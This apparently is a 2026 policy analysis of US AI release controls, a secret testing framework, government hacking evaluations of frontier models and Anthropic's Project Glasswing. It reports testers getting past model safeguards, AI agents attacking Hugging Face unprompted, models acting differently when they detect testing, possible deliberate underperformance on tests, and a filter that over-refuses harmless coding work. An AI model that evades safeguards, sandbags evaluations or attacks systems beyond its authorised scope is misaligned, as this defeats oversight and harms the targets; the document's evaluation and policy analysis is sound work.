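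On 29 June, the day before the government lifted the controls on Fable 5, RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. The reasoning is plausible, especially for foreign customers. A bank in Frankfurt learned in June that Washington could cut off its AI supplier without warning, and a Chinese model that it can download and run itself doesn't carry that risk. To test the forecast, someone would need to compare what foreign companies spent on American and Chinese models before and after June, and separate the effect of the shutdown from changes in price and quality.

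A less dramatic drawback is better documented. Anthropic acknowledges that the filter it added to restore access to Fable 5 blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. The company had already set its safeguards to refuse many requests that were probably innocent. The June alarm therefore continued to cause users small annoyances after the model returned, and nobody tallies them.

The restrictions also made it harder for companies to plan. Axios' *AI+ Government* described the administration's approach as a "shadow AI policy" of intervening without clear rules in individual companies. Any effect on investment will take time to appear in the data.

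### A framework the public can't read

The framework that the June order called for was meant to replace this improvisation. Officials finished it by the 1 August deadline, but Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), the large developers have read the framework, but officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A group of organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued federal agencies for the records (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). By mid-September the government had handed over 132 pages, which revealed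 the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

The government also reached an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. But in early November, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

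In *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for Lawfare, Conner (2026) lists some things outsiders still don't know: which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. Such a restriction could affect safety directly, because Britain's AI Security Institute was one of the bodies that tested Fable 5 before its release.

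The government has a reasonable case for keeping part of the framework secret. If it published its hacking tests, developers could train their models to do well on them, or to do badly on purpose. But it could keep the tests secret and still publish the pass mark and the appeals procedure, as a school can with its exams. It could also publish how many days officials have to make a decision, which seems unlikely to help an attacker.

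Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* argues that besides publishing a threshold, officials would need to examine how the developer plans to release the model and how training after the initial run has changed it.

### Proof of what licensing becomes, or of what happens without rules?

Opponents of licensing can point out that Dean Ball's warning about the June order came true within a month. The order's clause against licensing made no difference because officials used a different law. It is fair to doubt the promises in a new statute if a written promise can fail within ten days.

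Supporters of required testing mostly accept this description of events but blame the absence of rules. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the August framework "voluntary" in name only. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that the government had ended up with an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" because it had dismissed the risks and hired no experts (PYMNTS). Even as its model was being shut down, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

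The history of Fable 5 gives this view some support. Government testers had examined its safeguards before the release, but because there was no agreed pass mark, the testing did not protect Anthropic three days later. There was also no agreed way to judge how serious a newly discovered weakness was. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a weakness on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it and how easily they could find it. A weakness that adds nothing to what weaker models can do would score low on the first measure, which would have given officials a reason to wait.

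A published law might well have prevented the shutdown. Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, the commerce secretary would have needed to find an imminent catastrophic risk, which would have been difficult if the evidence was as weak as Anthropic says. But the secretary could have ignored that procedure and used export controls by calling the same worry a matter of foreign access or national security. A testing law that leaves the export-control route open would give companies a fair procedure that officials could skip when they wanted to act quickly. Supporters who want to answer Ball would have to close that route, or at least require the same evidence and the same quick appeal for an export order that shuts down a model at home.

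## What tests before release and limited release have achieved

A fair procedure for blocking models is little use if its tests can't find real dangers. We now have enough published results to judge whether tests can find dangerous hacking abilities, but there is much less evidence on biological weapons.

### What a test measures

A capability test measures what a model can do without restrictions, so testers switch off its safeguards, give it the tools it needs and tell it to break into a network. A safeguard test checks whether a customer could get that kind of help from the version on sale, so testers leave the safeguards on and try to get around them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 should do about equally well on a capability test, because they are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 should do much better on a safeguard test. If a developer publishes a model for download, the capability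 test matters far more, because users can remove the safeguards.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a big improvement, but attackers can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 59%. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also monitors accounts and makes the model more cautious with users it considers risky, so the true figure could be much lower. Even so, a high refusal rate doesn't guarantee that safeguards will hold. In 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that its testers had got past the safeguards of every system they had examined, though with some newer models this took hours instead of minutes.

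Neither kind of test covers what a model does without being asked, which was the problem when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Developers test for this separately. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope.

### Hacking tests from April to December 2026

AISI has tested models' hacking abilities since 2023. In April 2026 it tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Amodei later gave as his main reason for thinking it was time for binding rules. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of exercise. In the first, the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

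The second exercise, called The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

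The Last Ones had weak defences and a route that its designers had planted for the attacker to find. AISI therefore spent five months building Zero Energy, a network with stronger security controls and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke in without human help on every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

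| Model | Simulated target | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| The same | Industrial control system | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | All 11 that finished |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

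*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a typical successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer".

Going from no successes to nothing but successes looks like the sudden jump that Ball thought was the most believable part of the case against waiting. But some of the suddenness comes from the test, because a modest gain in reliability at each step can turn a model that almost always fails into one that usually succeeds. If an attack has 30 steps and a model must get every one right, a model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time will finish about 4% of its attempts. If it improves to 99%, it will finish about 74%.

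Tests with a range of difficulties show a smoother change. Irregular, a private company that tests models for developers, gave GPT-6 Astra 226 hacking challenges based on real systems. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. That is still a large improvement for one generation, but a regulator following these scores would have had more warning than one that checked only whether a model could finish Zero Energy.

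Testers can find dangerous hacking abilities, and they found this one before GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people can learn about a danger before a product is in general use. Gans questions that assumption, but this finding is good evidence for it.

### Biological risks are harder to test

Testers can't ask volunteers to build a biological weapon, so they have to use substitutes, the easiest of which is a written test. AISI found that models had overtaken PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, writing laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment had failed.

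In 2025, before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic ran a trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had the model, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%. Anthropic decided it couldn't rule out that the model would seriously help an amateur, and released it with stricter protections.

But a good plan may not lead to a working weapon. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran a trial in which 153 novices tried laboratory tasks similar to the steps needed to make a virus. Of those with AI models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The AI group did better in four of the five tasks, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. These results suggest that written tests exaggerated how much models helped beginners at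 the time. But those models are now more than a year old, and because such trials take months, their results describe models that developers have already replaced.

Requiring written tests by law would probably produce false alarms about biological risks, while requiring laboratory trials would delay every model by months. The reasonable compromise is to use written tests to decide which models need stronger safeguards, as Anthropic did, and to run occasional laboratory trials to check whether the written tests are still valid.

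### How tests miss dangers

A capability test shows what a model did with a certain amount of effort, and an attacker may put in more. AISI let Mythos Preview process up to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) in each attempt at The Last Ones, and its results were still improving at that limit. With earlier models, raising the limit from 10 million tokens to 100 million improved results by up to 59%. A run of that length cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. A criminal gang could easily afford ten times that, so a low score may only mean that the tester stopped too soon.

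Small numbers of attempts also make test results unreliable. If a model can complete an attack one time in ten, there is a 35% chance that it will fail ten attempts in a row. The tester would then record a zero, even though an attacker who tried a hundred companies would break into about ten of them. For the same reason, the improvement from 3 successes to 6 between versions of Mythos Preview could be partly luck.

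Test windows are also short. Constantin reports that AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra for testing from 10 to 13 November. Four days is enough when a typical run takes 15 hours, if testers run several copies at once. It would barely be enough for a three-day attack, or for testers who want to study the first results and try again with better tools. METR estimates that the length of tasks that models can complete is doubling every few months, so a fixed window will cover less and less of what they can do.

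Even a careful test applies only to the version and conditions tested. Testers normally start each model on a fresh network, for instance, but real networks may already contain the remains of an earlier attack. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that saved time and money by using another model's progress against the same target. Some models also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, so a good result may not predict how they behave in ordinary use.

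These weaknesses mostly make models look less dangerous than they are, so a model's failure on a capability test is weak evidence that it is safe. A law that certified models as safe because they scored low could create the same false confidence as the 737 MAX's approval did.

### How tests raise false alarms

An ability shown in a laboratory may do little harm outside it. AISI's simulated networks had no security staff watching for intruders, and setting off an alarm had no consequences for the model. On Zero Energy, a setup error also gave the models more initial access than intended. The results therefore don't establish that GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a well-defended bank. AISI was similarly cautious in April, when it wrote that it couldn't say whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

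The models were also tested with their safeguards switched off. If the safeguards on the public version work, most customers can't use the capability, so a rule that blocked the model on the capability test alone would hold back a product that was mostly safe to sell. A sensible pass mark would combine that test with a test of the safeguards, and require better safeguards as capability rises. A model that can't finish The Last Ones might need hardly any, while one that can break into Zero Energy for $168 should have to withstand a long and well-funded attempt to get past its safeguards.

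RAND recommends tests with active defenders, which would reduce false alarms. They would also make the tests more expensive and harder to repeat, because human defenders get tired and learn from each attempt. Automated defenders might solve this, though testers would have to decide how good an average company's defenders are.

### What developers did with the results

No agency seems to count how often tests have changed developers' plans. The best-known cases suggest that tests influence how a company releases a model more than whether it does. Anthropic added protections to Claude Opus 4. It gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations after finding out how well the model could hack, and said it wouldn't make the model generally available. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for hacking ability and put it on sale with safeguards. AISI agreed that the model met that threshold, but published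 its results on 1 December, about two weeks after the launch.

Opponents of required testing can argue that this is how a voluntary system should work, since companies ran the tests, took the results seriously and added protections without a law. In the break-even formula, the benefit of a legal requirement includes only the dangers it would prevent beyond those that voluntary action already prevents.

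Supporters can point out that two companies found serious hacking abilities in their models and, following their own policies, made different decisions. OpenAI may have been right to release GPT-6.2 Astra, since its safeguards may be strong enough and defenders everywhere can now use it. But OpenAI made that judgment itself, with a lot of revenue at stake. American officials may also have reviewed the model under their framework, but the framework's terms are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether officials could have stopped the launch or on what grounds.

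### The testers' time and money

Running a test costs little compared with building one. At the median prices, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs on the Zero Energy test network cost about $2,000 in total. The network took five months to design, build and secure, with help from the security firm SpecterOps and a review by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The first models to solve it did so every time, so evaluators can now tell whether the next model is better only by how quickly and cheaply it gets in.

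The 30-day reviews in American proposals allow plenty of time to run a test that already exists, but far too little to invent one. If officials wait until a model arrives before deciding what to measure, they will either miss the deadline or approve something they haven't properly examined. A government that wants short reviews has to pay people to build tests for abilities that models don't have yet, and accept that some of these tests will prove useless.

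Britain has spent more on testing AI than the United States. Its institute started with £100 million in 2023, and by 2025 it had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. That annual budget is large for a government testing body, but it was less than 1% of what OpenAI was spending on research and development at the time. Congress allowed the American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), up to $10 million in 2024.

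Both institutes also depend on developers for access. AISI needed OpenAI's cooperation to examine an unreleased version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its hacking safeguards switched off. By December AISI had published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, though it expects to test other companies' too. When the two institutes examined Kimi K3, a model from China's Moonshot AI, the way it was hosted limited them to a small set of tests, according to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). A legal duty to provide access would help with American developers, but much less with a foreign company that publishes its models for download.

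### Project Glasswing

A model that is good at breaking into software is also good at finding weaknesses for the software's owner to repair. Limited release tries to give owners a head start on those repairs. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with twelve partners, including itself, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. They could use Mythos Preview to search their own software and open-source software for flaws. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free usage and $4 million for groups that work on open-source security. More than 40 other organisations got access at launch, IBM joined in May, and about 150 more followed in June.

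Thomas Mosk, an economist at Queen Mary University of London, measured the results in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), using the public catalogue in which companies and researchers around the world record software flaws. The study compared 13 organisations (the launch partners and IBM) with 267 Chinese firms from October 2025 to September 2026. Anthropic doesn't let Chinese-controlled companies use any of its models, so none of these firms could join later and distort the comparison.

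The Glasswing firms had each been disclosing an average of 29 flaws a month. Relative to the Chinese firms, their disclosures rose by about 120%, or 36 extra flaws per firm each month. Disclosures of the more damaging kinds of flaw rose by about 150%, so the increase wasn't only in trivial flaws. Flaws found by the firms' own security teams rose from about 4 per firm each month to 32. Mosk also ran the same comparison as if the launch had happened a year earlier and found no effect, which supports the result.

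The 120% figure probably overstates Glasswing's own effect. When Mosk compared the same organisations with 26 large non-Chinese firms, up to the end of May, the increase was only about 40%. That comparison covers just the first two months, and the effect seems to have grown later, so the two figures don't necessarily conflict. But from July, the Glasswing firms could also use Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, which had gone on sale to the public, while Anthropic's rules still shut the Chinese firms out of its models. From then on, the comparison with Chinese firms measured the effect of access to the best American AI in general.

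Outsiders' reports of flaws in the Glasswing firms' products also roughly tripled, even though outsiders didn't have Mythos Preview. Many of the extra reports came from people who had no credited discoveries in 2024. Other AI tools may have made it easier for newcomers to find flaws. The study's most convincing result is therefore the eightfold rise in the firms' own discoveries, which accounts for about a third of the increase in disclosures.

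#### Attacks did not measurably fall

Finding flaws is meant to prevent attacks, but attackers exploited about as many of the Glasswing firms' flaws after the launch as before. In both periods, they exploited about 6.5 of the flaws disclosed each month within three months of disclosure. The share of newly disclosed flaws exploited within a month did fall relative to the Chinese firms, by about two thirds from 1.4%.

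Both can be true. Suppose a company discloses 400 flaws and attackers exploit 6 of them, or 1.5%. The next year it finds 400 more that no attacker knew about. If attackers still exploit 6, the share halves to 6 out of 800, or 0.75%, even though the company prevented no attacks.

Mosk acknowledges this and also warns that exploited flaws are so rare that the data could rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise or fall. Six months may also be too soon to see a benefit. Before Glasswing began, attackers had probably already found many of the flaws they used that summer. If defenders repaired flaws that attackers would otherwise have discovered in 2027, the benefit would not appear until then.

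The study weakens one argument against limited release. Publishing a flaw tells attackers where to look, and many users are slow to install fixes, so many more disclosures could have made things worse. There is no sign that attackers took advantage of the extra disclosures. Glasswing seems to have helped defenders do much more useful work, but we can't yet conclude that it made anyone safer.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

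Within a month of the launch, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical, and they had not yet disclosed most of them. Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 organisations. At that rate, disclosing 10,000 would take 21 months. The two figures cover slightly different organisations and kinds of flaw, but those differences are far too small to explain the gap. Companies normally disclose a flaw once they have a fix, so many of these flaws had probably not been fixed yet.

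Mosk found no sign that repairs had slowed down. Companies fixed flaws reported through one large programme about as quickly as before, and the groups that maintain versions of Linux still typically passed on repairs within a day of publication. But these measures include only flaws that have reached the public catalogue, so they could miss delays in dealing with the rest.

Even a finished software fix protects only the people who install it. A large company may install it within days, while a dentist's office might not notice it for a year. A government that wants limited release to reduce harm should therefore probably spend less effort deciding who gets the model first and more helping people fix and update their software.

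### How long a hold can help

Holding a model back helps defenders only until attackers can use an equally capable one, most likely an open-weight model. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

AISI made this estimate by finding which older closed model each new open model matched. On 70 short hacking tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, so it was 4 months behind. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November, which makes the gap almost 7 months. AISI considers the second result weaker because it comes from fewer tests. It also says its methods probably slightly understate what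 open models can do.

Mythos Preview was an unusually large step forward, so its rivals might take longer than usual to match it. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July, finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts, only about three months after AISI reported the first success by any model. But it averaged 17 steps, close to Opus 4.6 and well short of Mythos Preview's 22. On a separate test of 41 known browser flaws, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, but it never achieved the most serious kind, which the strongest American models managed for about 20 of the flaws.

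If the usual gap of four to seven months applied, open models as good as Mythos Preview would have been due between August and November 2026, and ones as good as GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June 2027. Defenders have only those months to find flaws, repair them and get the repairs installed. Before Glasswing, its members typically took about 110 days to fix a flaw that the large reporting programme had sent them, and they fixed only 28% within 90 days. At that pace, if a company finds a flaw on the first day, its customers have about ten days to install the repair with a four-month gap, or about 100 with a seven-month one.

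A 30-day hold is clearly too short to repair much software. It may still be useful if the model has good safeguards when it goes on sale, because most attackers then have to wait for an open model, and defenders keep their advantage for the full 4 to 7 months. If the safeguards are poor, the advantage ends on the day of release. Safeguard test results should therefore influence how long a hold lasts, though the June order's fixed maximum limits how much they can.

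A company that holds its model back also gives defenders less time if its rivals don't do the same. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public on 23 April, 16 days after Glasswing began, and it completed The Last Ones as often as the first version of Mythos Preview had. GPT-5.5 was weaker at turning flaws into working attacks, and its public version restricted risky uses, so Anthropic's caution still had some value. But a criminal who could get past OpenAI's safeguards could have used GPT-5.5 even while Anthropic held Mythos Preview back.

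Longer holds do more harm to the defenders who are left out. Independent researchers, who earn money by reporting flaws to companies, couldn't use Mythos Preview. Those who had specialised in the Glasswing firms' software reported 57% fewer flaws in it, though they reported more in other companies' products, which presumably made those products safer. Chinese companies were excluded entirely, although people in other countries use their products. The Chinese firms with the most recorded flaws included the router makers Tenda and TOTOLINK, and criminals use networks of infected routers to attack other targets. Keeping a defensive tool from Chinese router makers may therefore leave routers in American homes open to attack.

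Glasswing also wasn't much of a trial in Guerreiro and colleagues' sense of a limited release that reveals whether a product is harmful. Anthropic chose partners it trusted, so their good behaviour is almost no evidence of what the public would do with the model. Only safeguard tests or a gradual release to ordinary customers could show that.

This approach depends on defenders being able to use the model to remove the danger before attackers arrive. Software companies can repair a flaw and send the fix to millions of machines overnight, but nobody can update people's immune systems that way. Researchers might use a model that is good at biology to design vaccines, but testing and manufacturing them would usually take much longer than seven months. If a model could help someone start a pandemic, giving trusted laboratories a few months of early access would achieve much less than Glasswing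 did, and the decision to release it would depend almost entirely on whether its safeguards worked and whether anyone could download it.
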